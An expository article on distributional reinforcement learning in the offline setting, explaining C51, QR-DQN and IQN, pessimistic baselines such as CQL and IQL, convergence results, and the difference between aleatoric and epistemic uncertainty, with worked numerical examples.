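# Why modelling the full return distribution can matter for offline reinforcement learning

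## What is a return distribution, and why is learning from a fixed dataset hard?

In offline reinforcement learning, a computer learns to make sequences of decisions from a fixed set of recorded experience, without trying anything out itself. Most offline methods predict the average reward that will follow each possible decision. Distributional reinforcement learning methods instead predict the range of possible rewards and their probabilities. Researchers developed them mainly for systems that learn by acting, and have since applied them to fixed datasets. The main difficulty there is a different one, which is predicting the results of decisions that don't appear in the data.

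### Rewards, returns and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, interacts with an environment. In the usual formulation (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), the agent observes a state s at each step, such as the robot's joint angles or the picture on the game screen. It picks an action a according to its policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment then produces a reward r, a number that scores the immediate result, and a next state s′. Both can be random. The standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that their probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

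A single reward is a poor guide, because an action may pay off much later. Algorithms therefore work with the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

Z = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The return is random because the same action in the same state can lead to different outcomes. The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the mean return after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. An agent with accurate Q-values for a good policy can act well just by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

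Estimating Q-values by averaging complete runs would take a great many runs. The Bellman equation offers a shortcut. The return from this step equals the first reward plus the discounted return from the next step, and the same must hold for the averages:

Q(s,a) = E[r + γQ(s′,a′)]

Here E is the average over the possible rewards, next states and next actions a′ that the policy might pick. An algorithm can start with arbitrary guesses for every Q-value, use them to compute the right-hand side, take the results as its new guesses, and repeat. For a fixed policy in a fully known environment, the guesses converge to the true Q-values. To find the best policy instead of evaluating an existing one, Q-learning replaces the average over next actions with the maximum, so the target becomes r + γ max Q(s′,a′).

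Real problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network called the critic makes the predictions. Training moves each prediction towards a target that includes the network's own prediction for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. When actions are continuous, as with motor forces, it is hard to compute the maximum predicted value over all actions, so actor-critic methods train a second network, the actor, to output actions with high predicted values.

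### From the mean to the distribution

Suppose a state has two actions, each of which ends the episode. The safe action always gives a reward of 10. The risky action gives 20 with probability 0.9 and −70 with probability 0.1. The Q-values are 10 and 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 70 = 11, so an agent that compares only means always chooses the risky action. That is the right decision for someone who will face the choice thousands of times and cares only about the total. But the Q-values don't show that the risky action has a one in ten chance of cancelling the reward from seven safe choices.

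The return distribution, Z(s,a), is the probability distribution of the return after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. For example, a safe action might always return 10, while a risky one returns 20 with probability 0.9 and −70 with probability 0.1. A scalar critic outputs only the mean of this distribution, while a distributional critic approximates the whole distribution, for instance as probabilities on a fixed grid of returns (the C51 algorithm) or as a set of quantiles.

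Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea into deep reinforcement learning, though they cite forerunners from as early as 1973. Their starting point is the distributional Bellman equation, which drops the averages from the ordinary one:

Z(s,a) =ᴰ r + γZ(s′,a′)

The small D means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. We can therefore sample a return for this state and action by drawing a reward and a next state, drawing the next action from the policy, and drawing a return for that next state and action, which we discount and add to the reward. Discounting squeezes the distribution towards zero, the reward shifts it, and randomness in the next state and action mixes several such distributions into one. Averaging both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

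Suppose an earlier state has a single action, which gives a reward of 2 and leads to the choice above, where the agent chooses the risky action. With γ = 0.9, the return from the earlier state is 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20 with probability 0.9, and 2 − 0.9 × 70 = −61 with probability 0.1. A scalar critic passes back only the mean, 11.9, while a distributional critic passes back both possible returns and their probabilities.

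*Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) lists rewards, transitions between states, and the policy's choices as the sources of randomness in a return, but not lack of data. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) makes explicit that the return distribution describes chance in the outcomes and is not designed to capture uncertainty in the estimate. This distinction matters a great deal once the data is fixed.

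### What a fixed dataset takes away

In the offline setting, the algorithm must learn the best policy it can from a dataset of recorded steps, without further interaction. Each step consists of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The policy, or mixture of policies, that collected the data is called the behaviour policy. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medical treatment as an example. No clinician would let a half-trained policy experiment on patients, but hospitals hold records of past treatments and their outcomes. The restriction is milder for robots and dialogue systems, where new trials are possible but expensive.

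One option is behaviour cloning, which imitates the actions in the data. It rarely does better than the behaviour policy, and a small mistake can lead to more by taking the learned policy into unfamiliar states. Levine and colleagues recount a result showing that even if the learner sees the optimal action in every recorded state, its expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. If the learner instead gathers new states by running its own policy, the number grows only linearly.

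Improving on the data means acting differently from it, so the critic must predict the value of out-of-distribution actions, which the dataset rarely or never contains in the given state. Training already depends on these predictions, because in the target r + γ max Q(s′,a′) the next state s′ comes from the dataset but the maximum covers every possible a′. The critic has to extrapolate for out-of-distribution actions, with few or no recorded outcomes to correct it. Its estimates may be too high or too low, and the maximum favours those that are too high.

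For example, suppose ten actions each have a true value of 10, and the critic's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 3. Each prediction is correct on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 14.6. Bootstrapping then passes this overestimate to the preceding state, where taking another maximum adds to it.

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) gives a bound on this accumulation. After one round of training, the error in a Q-value is at most that round's fitting error plus γ times the error inherited from the next state, taken at the action where that error is largest. If every round adds an error of 1 and γ is 0.99, the bound climbs towards 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

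An agent that learns by acting makes the same overestimates, but it corrects them when it tries the overrated action, gets less reward than expected, and lowers its prediction. Overestimates can even help by leading the agent to try new actions. An agent learning from a fixed dataset can't test its predictions this way, so its overestimates remain uncorrected.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) isolated this effect in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One agent acted and learned from the results. A second agent trained alongside it with the same algorithm and the same stream of experience, but never acted. The second agent did far worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. Because the two agents shared their data and algorithm, neither can account for the gap. In another test,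 an agent trained on an expert's recordings soon began to choose non-expert actions whose values it overestimated, and it failed to learn the task.

This problem differs from ordinary overfitting, which more data should fix. Kumar and colleagues trained a standard actor-critic method on expert recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Its predicted Q-values were large and positive, but its actual returns were negative, and enlarging the dataset did not close the gap.

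This failure does not always occur, though. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) trained agents on recorded play from 60 Atari games with no correction for out-of-distribution actions. They used DQN, a Q-learning agent with a scalar critic, and scored it on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a DQN agent that had learned by playing. Trained offline, DQN reached a median of 83.4% with its original optimiser and 111.9% with Adam. Their data was unusually broad, because it included everything the recorded agents did from the start of training to their final policy, and an Atari controller offers at most 18 actions, whereas a robot with continuous motor forces has infinitely many. The harm from overestimation therefore depends heavily on how well the data covers the available actions, and few practical datasets cover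 them so well. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the mismatch between data and learned policy as the central problem of the field.

### Pessimism and two scalar baselines

Most offline methods include some safeguard against this problem. Some constrain the policy to stay near the recorded actions. Fujimoto and colleagues, for example, train a generative model of the dataset's actions and choose only among actions close to its outputs. Such a constraint can greatly limit performance when the behaviour policy is poor, because a policy that must match nearly random behaviour will itself be nearly random, even where the data would support a much better one.

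Pessimism instead lowers predicted returns where the data gives little support. The reason is that overrating an unfamiliar action is riskier than underrating it, since the agent will take an overrated action but at worst misses an improvement by avoiding an underrated one. If the penalty is too strong, though, the agent learns little beyond what the dataset already contains.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds a penalty to the usual squared error between prediction and target:

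α × (average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the dataset's actions)

Minimising it lowers predictions for actions that the learned policy favours and raises them for actions in the data. The weight α sets the strength of this effect. If α is large enough, then with high probability the average Q-value under the policy is no higher than the policy's true value in the recorded states. The guarantee covers only that average, so the Q-value of an action common in the data can still be too high.

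*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates an action outside the dataset. IQL learns a state value V(s) as an upper expectile of the Q-values of recorded actions, and trains the critic towards r + γV(s′). It then extracts a policy from the trained critic by imitating recorded actions, with more weight on those whose Q-value exceeds V(s).

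An expectile is a lopsided mean that minimises squared error with weight τ on values above it and 1 − τ on values below it. At τ = 0.5 it equals the ordinary mean value of the recorded actions, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the highest value among them, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains.

IQL takes its expectile over actions, after the critic has averaged over outcomes, so it is not a distributional method. Kostrikov and colleagues considered the simpler design of taking an expectile directly over the training targets, but rejected it because a high target may reflect a lucky transition rather than a good action. For example, if the safe and risky actions are equally common in the data, IQL's V(s) rises from 10.5 towards 11 as τ rises from 0.5 towards 1. An expectile over the raw payments would rise towards 20, which neither action earns on average.

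The same paper notes that distributional methods would also face this extrapolation problem offline and need similar constraints. They would still have to extrapolate to predict the return distribution for an action that nobody took.

### The benchmarks

Three collections of data supply most of the evidence on these methods. The DQN Replay Dataset (Agarwal and colleagues) holds the complete training experience of five DQN agents on each of 60 Atari games, about 50 million steps per agent. The games repeat the previous action with probability 0.25, which makes every return partly random. D4RL is a suite of mostly simulated control tasks, including robot locomotion and the harder Ant Maze, where an agent must stitch together pieces of several mediocre recorded routes to reach a goal. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) comprises 85 datasets over eight types of environment and tests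 stitching, long tasks and control under randomness. It was originally designed for reaching arbitrary goals, so studies of ordinary reward maximisation use single-task variants. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes how these variants fix one goal and relabel the recorded steps with rewards for reaching it.

### Two reasons to want the distribution

One reason to learn the return distribution is to choose actions by a criterion other than mean return. An agent might instead rank actions by the average of their worst 10% of outcomes, a criterion called conditional value at risk (CVaR). The risky action then scores −70 and the safe one 10, so the agent chooses the safe action instead. A critic that outputs only the mean returns, 11 and 10, cannot be used to make this choice, even if those means are exact.

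The other reason is to learn the mean better. Training a network to predict the full distribution might yield more accurate Q-values than training it on the mean alone. The agent still acts on Q-values, so it would still take the risk if they were correct. Ma and colleagues appeal to a richer training signal, as do Dong, Zheng and colleagues in *Value Flows* (2025). It is less clear why that signal should help. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists possible explanations, including less variable predictions, a more stable learning target and useful side tasks for the network, but acknowledges that theory lagged well behind the empirical results.

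An agent whose objective includes controlling risk has a reason to use the return distribution, provided the critic estimates bad outcomes accurately. Whether learning the distribution also improves estimates of the mean return depends on how neural networks train, and only controlled comparisons can settle it. A higher average score on D4RL or OGBench is evidence of better mean estimates, but it does not show whether the critic estimates bad outcomes accurately.

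## How do C51 and quantile methods represent returns?

A return distribution can have any shape, but a neural network has a fixed number of outputs, so every distributional critic stores an approximation. C51 fixes a list of possible returns and learns the probability of each. Quantile methods such as QR-DQN fix the probabilities and learn the corresponding returns. The target from the distributional Bellman equation rarely fits either format exactly, so each update has to approximate the target too. These approximations can shift the mean, which most agents use to choose actions, and can remove a rare loss from the distribution.

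### C51: fixed returns, learned probabilities

Bellemare and colleagues named C51 after its 51 fixed returns, which they call atoms. In their Atari experiments these ran from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. For each action, the critic outputs 51 numbers θᵢ, which a softmax turns into positive probabilities that sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

The Q-value is the mean of this distribution, Σ pᵢzᵢ, where the zᵢ are the fixed returns. Training on one recorded step (s, a, r, s′) works as follows:

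1. Compute the Q-value of every action in the next state s′ and pick the action with the highest one.
2. Take the predicted distribution for that action and replace each fixed return z with r + γz, keeping its probability. If the episode has ended, the target is simply r.
3. Move any result that lies outside the range to the nearest end of it.
4. Split the probability of each result between the two fixed returns on either side of it, giving more to the closer one. This is the projection.
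5. Adjust the network so that its probabilities for (s, a) move towards the projected ones.

In symbols, the projected probability of zᵢ is

mᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ × max(0, 1 − |clip(r + γzⱼ) − zᵢ| / Δ)

where Δ is the spacing of the grid and clip is the operation in step 3.

For example, suppose the grid has only three returns, 0, 5 and 10. The reward is 1, the discount is 0.9, and the next state's distribution puts half its probability on 0 and half on 10. The scaled and shifted returns are 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 and 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The 10 is already on the grid, so it keeps its probability of 0.5. The 1 is a fifth of the way from 0 to 5, so four fifths of its 0.5 probability goes to 0 and one fifth goes to 5. The projected probabilities for 0, 5 and 10 are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5.

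The projection keeps the mean at 5.5, whereas rounding each result to the nearest fixed return would have moved the 1 to 0 and lowered the mean to 5. But the projection raises the variance from 20.25 to 22.25, because splitting a single return between two neighbours spreads it out.

With 51 returns, one projection adds a variance of at most 0.2² = 0.04, but this accumulates through bootstrapping. If γ is 0.99, repeated projections can give a perfectly predictable return a variance of up to 0.04/(1 − 0.99²), or about 2, which is a standard deviation of 1.4 on a scale from −10 to 10. This may explain why Bellemare and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the learned distributions were often close to bell curves even though the Atari games they used were deterministic. They suspected that repeated discounting and discretisation were the cause. Some of the width of a C51 distribution can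 therefore come from the grid rather than from chance in the environment.

Code for the projection must also handle results that fall exactly on the grid separately, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in its sample code. The usual code finds a result's two neighbours by rounding down and up, then weights each by the result's distance from the other. When a result is already on the grid, like the 10 above, both neighbours are the same point and both weights are zero, so half the probability in that example would be lost.

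Step 5 uses the cross-entropy loss, −Σ mᵢ log pᵢ, the standard loss for training a network to sort inputs into categories. It is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the projected ones. The loss doesn't depend on how far apart the returns are. If the target puts all its probability on 0, a prediction split equally between 0 and 5 has the same loss as one split equally between 0 and 10, although their means are 2.5 and 5. The same loss can also train a critic on a mean return alone, once that number is converted into probabilities over categories.

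C51's design remains in use. *XQCfD* (2026), an actor-critic method that starts from previously collected data, uses C51's projection and loss but takes the next action from the actor instead of searching for the best one. The offline method in *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) applies the projection to a target that sums several recorded rewards before bootstrapping.

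### The cost of a fixed range

If the reward in the same example is 3, the shifted and scaled returns are 3 and 12, with a mean of 7.5. The 12 is above the top of the grid, so clipping moves its probability of 0.5 to 10. The 3 lies between two grid points, so its probability is split, with 0.2 going to 0 and 0.3 to 5. The mean of the resulting distribution is 6.5, because clipping reduced the larger return.

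This error can change a decision. The risky action from earlier returns 20 with probability 0.9 and −70 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 11, against 10 for the safe action. C51's original range of −10 to 10 turns the 20 into 10 and the −70 into −10, which lowers the mean to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. An agent that maximises the mean would then choose the safe action, but only because the range cuts off half of the risky action's gain. With a range of −10 to 20, the mean would be 17, because the range would include the full gain but still reduce the loss from 70 to 10.

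Clipping errors also spread between states. *Quotient-Categorical Representations for Bellman-Compatible Average-Reward Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this result for a related setting, in which the agent maximises its average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. In that setting too, interpolating between grid points preserves the mean, but clipping at the ends of the grid changes it, and these changes affect the predicted means of other states.

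C51's fixed range of returns may help offline because no Q-value can exceed the largest return in the range. Bootstrapped overestimates therefore cannot grow without limit, but they can still be large enough to make the agent choose a bad action.

Bellemare and colleagues chose their range of returns from preliminary experiments on five games. The range can sometimes be calculated from the reward rule instead. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) sets the lower end to −(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of a reward of −1 at each of T steps, and the upper end to about 0. For γ = 0.99 and T = 100, the range is about −63 to 0.

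Where no such rule exists, a very wide range avoids clipping but spaces the same number of fixed returns further apart. *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore learns the ends of the range during training. On continuous control tasks, this method was competitive with a fixed range in most cases and clearly better in several, most notably with simulated humanoids.

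### QR-DQN: fixed probabilities, learned returns

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* introduced QR-DQN, which outputs N returns for each action and gives each a probability of 1/N. The Atari version used N = 200. The returns can take any value, so the method needs no preset range or projection onto a grid.

Each output estimates a quantile, the value below which a stated fraction of outcomes falls. The method divides the distribution into N slices of equal probability and uses the quantile at the middle of each slice:

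τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2N)

With four outputs, the quantile levels are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, the midpoints of four equal slices of probability. Each output represents all the returns in its slice, and the slice's median has the smallest average distance to them. Using the midpoints therefore gives the N-value approximation with the smallest Wasserstein distance to the true distribution.

The network never sees the true quantiles, only one target at a time. Quantile regression, a method from statistics, makes it possible to learn from these. If u is the target minus the prediction, the loss for level τ is

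ρ_τ(u) = τ|u| if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|u| if u < 0

For τ = 0.9, a prediction that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. (The paper's prose swaps these two weights, but its formula has them this way round.)

Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, derive the resulting update. The prediction rises by ατ when a target lies above it and falls by α(1 − τ) when a target lies below it, where α is the learning rate. The two movements balance when

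τ × P(target above) = (1 − τ) × P(target below)

The probabilities of the target falling above and below the prediction add up to 1, so the upward and downward movements balance when the probability of falling below is τ, which makes the prediction the τ-quantile. The size of each movement does not depend on how far away the target is. Squared error moves the prediction more when the target is further away, and its movements balance at the mean.

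To bootstrap, QR-DQN picks the next action with the highest mean predicted return and turns each of that action's N predicted returns into a target, r + γθⱼ(s′,a′). It then compares every prediction for the current state and action with every target. With N = 200, this takes 40,000 comparisons for each recorded step.

The quantile loss has a sharp corner at zero, so its slope stays the same however small the error becomes. The paper suggested that this might hamper neural networks, and rounded off the corner with the Huber loss:

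L_κ(u) = ½u² if |u| ≤ κ, and κ(|u| − ½κ) otherwise

The quantile Huber loss multiplies this by the same lopsided weights:

ρ_τ^κ(u) = |τ − 1{u < 0}| × L_κ(u)

where 1{u < 0} is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. The threshold κ sets the width of the rounded part, and QR-DQN's main version used κ = 1.

Rounding the quantile loss changes what the network learns, because for errors smaller than κ the loss is a lopsided squared error, which is minimized by an expectile rather than a quantile. If a return is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its 0.9 quantile is 1, but with κ = 1 the loss is smallest at 0.9. The difference is negligible when returns vary by hundreds, but it matters when they all lie between 0 and 1.

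The paper also checked the learned distribution directly in a small grid world with random wind. The agent followed a fixed policy for 10,000 episodes and learned 32 quantiles. The Wasserstein distance between these quantiles and the returns from 1,000 separate runs fell during training. This is good evidence that the method can recover a return distribution when the policy is fixed and the data come from running that policy.

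### When quantiles miss a rare loss

Quantiles can miss an outcome that is less likely than the lowest level they track. For the risky action, the loss of 70 makes up the lowest 10% of the distribution. The four levels 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 are all above 0.1, so the correct value at each is 20. Their average is therefore 20, whereas the true mean is 11.

This follows from the update rule. Suppose the prediction for level 0.125 starts at 0. The target is 20 nine times in ten, which raises the prediction by 0.125α, and −70 one time in ten, which lowers it by 0.875α. The prediction therefore rises by 0.1125α − 0.0875α = 0.025α per update on average and climbs until it reaches 20, and more training data would not change this.

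Ten quantiles, at levels 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, give the correct mean in this case. The first has the value −70 and the other nine have the value 20, so the mean is (−70 + 9 × 20)/10 = 11. Using more quantiles does not always improve accuracy. With sixteen, two lie in the lowest 10%, which overstates the probability of the loss as 2/16 instead of 1/10 and gives a mean of 8.75.

With five quantiles, the lowest level is exactly 0.1, and every number from −70 to 20 satisfies the balance condition at that level. The estimated mean could be anything from 2 to 20. Because of ambiguities like this one, the convergence that Rowland and colleagues prove for quantile learning, which holds with probability 1 for a fixed policy, is only to a set of possible answers.

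Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, bound the error in the mean that remains after unlimited training. If all rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the error with m quantiles is at most

(R_max − R_min) / (2m(1 − γ)²)

The risky action ends the episode, so γ can be set to 0. With four quantiles, the bound is then 90/8 = 11.25 and the actual error is 9; with sixteen, the bound is 90/32 ≈ 2.8 and the error is 2.25. Over long horizons, the factor (1 − γ)² makes the bound far looser. In tests on small problems, sixteen quantiles did about as well as 128, and the paper concludes that tens of quantiles are usually enough in practice.

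An agent that must avoid disasters may need many more quantiles than one that only needs to estimate the mean. Even with QR-DQN's 200 quantiles, the lowest is at the 0.0025 level, so they can miss a catastrophic loss that happens once in 500 attempts, a probability of 0.002. C51 can represent arbitrarily small probabilities, provided its range of returns includes the loss.

Bootstrapping adds another source of error, because a few quantiles of the next state's distribution do not determine the same quantiles one step earlier. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves this with a state that leads to one of two others with equal probability. Two versions of the problem have identical tracked quantiles in both later states, but with ten quantiles and γ = 0.9, the first state's lowest tracked quantile is 0.09 in one version and 0.135 in the other. An algorithm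 that stores only the tracked quantiles gives the first state the same estimates in both versions, so it must be wrong in at least one.

### Implicit quantile networks

QR-DQN tracks the same quantile levels throughout training. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) instead makes the level an input. Its implicit quantile network (IQN) takes a state and a number τ between 0 and 1 and outputs, for each action, the return at that quantile, so one network can represent the whole quantile curve from the worst outcomes to the best.

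IQN first turns τ into a list of features:

φⱼ(τ) = max(0, Σᵢ cos(πiτ)wᵢⱼ + bⱼ), with i running from 0 to 63

The network learns the weights wᵢⱼ and bⱼ. It multiplies the resulting features elementwise by the features it computes from the state, and its final layers turn the products into returns. During training, IQN draws one random set of levels for the current state and another for the next, and applies the quantile Huber loss to every pair of prediction and target.

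Dabney and colleagues varied the size of these sets of quantile levels on six Atari games. Larger sets sped up early learning considerably, but eight levels in each were enough for most of the long-term benefit. The researchers had expected that a single level in each set might bring performance close to DQN's, because the loss would then have no extra predictions to learn from. Instead, this version still reached about three times DQN's score, so the number of simultaneous predictions cannot explain the whole improvement.

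To choose an action, IQN averages its outputs at 32 random levels. This avoids the blind spot of a fixed set but adds noise. If the network has learned the risky action's distribution perfectly, about one level in ten falls in the part with the loss, and the estimate averages 11 over many draws. But an estimate from 32 levels has a standard deviation of about 4.8, and in roughly 40% of draws it falls below 10, so the agent would choose the safe action. Dabney and colleagues saw little sensitivity to the number of levels in an informal check on Atari, but such close choices between a sure return and a rare large loss may be uncommon there.

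The random levels can be limited to part of the distribution. Averaging the outputs for levels between 0 and 0.1 estimates the 10% CVaR, the mean return over the worst 10% of outcomes. Changing the range of levels can therefore make the agent more or less risk-averse without changing the form of its critic. Offline methods can also apply pessimism to each quantile separately, instead of only to the mean.

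*Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that IQN inherits the bootstrapping problem of quantile learning, since each update still uses a finite set of quantiles. Some later methods learn expectiles alongside quantiles, and others, including flow-based critics, work with samples of returns. IQN's basic design also does not guarantee that the output for level 0.4 is at least as high as the output for level 0.3. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) describes variants that enforce this order.

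### What is proved about convergence

Each update applies the right-hand side of the distributional Bellman equation to the predictions for every state and action. For a fixed policy and exact distributions, Bellemare and colleagues prove that this update is a contraction in Wasserstein distance, meaning that it reduces the largest distance between any two sets of predictions to at most γ times what it was. Adding a reward shifts both distributions equally, discounting shrinks the distance between them by a factor of γ, and mixing over next states cannot increase the largest distance. Repeated updates therefore converge to the true return distributions from any starting guess.

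Whether the update is a contraction depends on the distance used. Two certain returns of 10 and 11 are a Wasserstein distance of 1 apart, and discounting by 0.9 reduces that to 0.9. Their total variation distance, which depends only on how much probability the distributions share, is at its maximum both before and after discounting, so the update is not a contraction in that distance.

The guarantee fails once the update also picks the best next action. Bellemare and colleagues give an example with two states and no discounting. The first state leads to the second, which offers a choice between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability, for a mean of 0.01. Suppose the critic underestimates both of the gamble's payoffs by 0.02 and is right about everything else. The gamble's estimated mean is then −0.01, so the update selects the certain 0 and copies it to the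 first state, turning an error of 0.02 in the gamble's distribution into an error of 1 in the first state's.

The mean in the first state is off by only 0.01. In general, the means still converge to the optimal Q-values at the usual rate, even when the distributions fluctuate. If two actions tie for the best mean, the predicted distribution can alternate forever between the two actions' return distributions. This doesn't reduce the expected return of an agent that maximises the mean, but an agent that needs the probability of a bad outcome might get a different estimate after each update.

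C51 adds a projection to the exact update. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) shows that this projection can break the contraction in most versions of the Wasserstein distance. The update still contracts by a factor of √γ in the Cramér distance, which compares the cumulative probabilities of two distributions. If all returns lie within the grid's range, the squared Cramér distance between the final predictions and the truth is at most Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the grid spacing. A finer grid lowers this bound. But at C51's settings, with a spacing of 0.4 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 40. The grid's range has width 20, so the squared distance between any two distributions on it is at most 20, and the bound is too loose to be informative.

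The same paper proves that a version of C51 finds the best policy if that policy is unique and no target falls outside the range. The proof relies on the projection preserving the mean. This version uses a table of states instead of a neural network, and it replaces the cross-entropy step with a weighted average of old and new probabilities.

For quantiles, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* proves that the approximated update for a fixed policy is still a contraction, measured by the largest gap between matching quantiles. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that with m quantiles, the error from using n samples is at most proportional to √(m log(m)/n), if the number of states and the required confidence stay the same. Under this bound, doubling the number of quantiles requires slightly more than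 twice the data to keep the same accuracy. For categorical methods like C51, *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) recounts proofs that the error shrinks as fast as any method could achieve.

These guarantees don't cover actions missing from the dataset, because they assume either known probabilities or samples for every state and action that matters. Without samples, the contraction still holds in principle, but the algorithm can't carry out the update.

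### The original Atari results

All three algorithms first proved themselves on 57 Atari games, with agents that learned by playing. Dabney and colleagues compare them on a scale where 100% is the score of a human player:

| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% | 1 |
| C51 | 701% | 178% | 1 |
| QR-DQN | 864% | 193% | 3 |
| IQN | 1019% | 218% | 5 |
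| Rainbow | 1189% | 230% | 2 |

Rainbow combines C51 with several other improvements to DQN. The scores are the best each agent reached during training, which overstates the performance of all of them, and there were few runs. The original QR-DQN paper reported a mean of 915% and a median of 211%.

The means also depend heavily on a few games. Bellemare and colleagues first published a mean of 1010% for C51 and later corrected it to 701%, but the median did not change. The whole difference in the mean came from Atlantis, where they had run the evaluation for longer than the standard 30 minutes.

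Still, the improvement over DQN is too large and widespread to be an artefact of the scoring method, since C51 beat DQN on 50 of the 57 games. Its cause is harder to identify, because the methods can differ from DQN in other ways. QR-DQN, for example, changed the loss and outputs but also switched the optimiser to Adam, and the offline results of Agarwal and colleagues show that switching to Adam alone can raise DQN's score considerably.

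## What kind of uncertainty does a return distribution describe?

A return distribution describes randomness in the outcomes, not how much data supports the estimate. A critic trained on ten records can therefore output the same distribution as one trained on ten million.

### Chance and missing data

Ma and colleagues list rewards, transitions and the policy's own choices as three sources of randomness in the return. Rewards are random when the same bet pays different amounts. Transitions are random when a robot's foot slips on some steps but not others. The policy's choices can make the return vary even if nothing else is random. Suppose an action leads to a state with two options, one that always gives a reward of 10 and one that always gives 20, and the policy picks between them by flipping a coin. Without discounting, the return from the first action is 10 or 20 with equal probability.

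A return distribution describes aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data the agent collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, so more data would reduce it. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe epistemic uncertainty as a set of plausible environments that agree with the records but differ where records are missing. Later interaction can rule out some of these environments. They therefore argue that a policy that will keep adapting after training should still give some probability to unrecorded actions.

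What counts as chance also depends on what the agent observes. Suppose the risky action loses 70 only when a valve is stuck. If the agent can't see the valve, the loss looks random, and adding a sensor to the valve would make it predictable but collecting more records would not. Park and colleagues note that almost every real-world environment is stochastic in this sense, because agents observe only part of it.

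### Ten records of the risky action

Suppose the dataset contains ten independent records of the risky action from earlier, which has a one in ten chance of returning −70 instead of 20. The chance that none of them contain the loss is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If none do, a critic that fits the records perfectly predicts a return of 20 with certainty, as it would for a safe action that always returns 20. Its Q-value is then 20 instead of the true 11.

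There is a 39% chance that exactly one record shows the loss, in which case the fitted distribution happens to be correct. In the remaining 26% of cases, two or more records show the loss and the fitted mean is 2 or lower, so the agent would avoid an action that is slightly better on average than the safe one. The critic's output does not show which of the three cases has occurred.

It takes 44 records to bring the chance of missing the loss below 1%. For a loss that happens once in 500 attempts, it takes about 1,500 records to bring that chance below 5%.

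Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* that, with enough data, the variance of the fitted distribution should approach the aleatoric uncertainty, but that distributional reinforcement learning does not by itself separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. For example, the spike at 20 has zero variance, which is an estimate of how much the return varies by chance. It does not reflect the uncertainty from having only ten records, which are too few to make that estimate reliable.

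### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance gives each kind of uncertainty its own term. Let m stand for one of the environments that the data leave possible. Then

Var(Z) = E[Var(Z | m)] + Var(E[Z | m])

The first term, the aleatoric part, is the variance of the return within each possible environment, averaged over all of them. The second, the epistemic part, is the variance of the mean return across possible environments. It falls to zero once the data determine the mean return.

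Suppose we know that the risky action returns either 20 or −70, but not how often it returns each. Before seeing any data, we consider every loss probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The table shows the two terms after ten records without a loss, and after 1,000 records with 100 losses.

| Records | Expected return | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, no losses | 12.5 | 571 | 48 |
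| 1,000, 100 losses | 10.9 | 733 | 0.7 |

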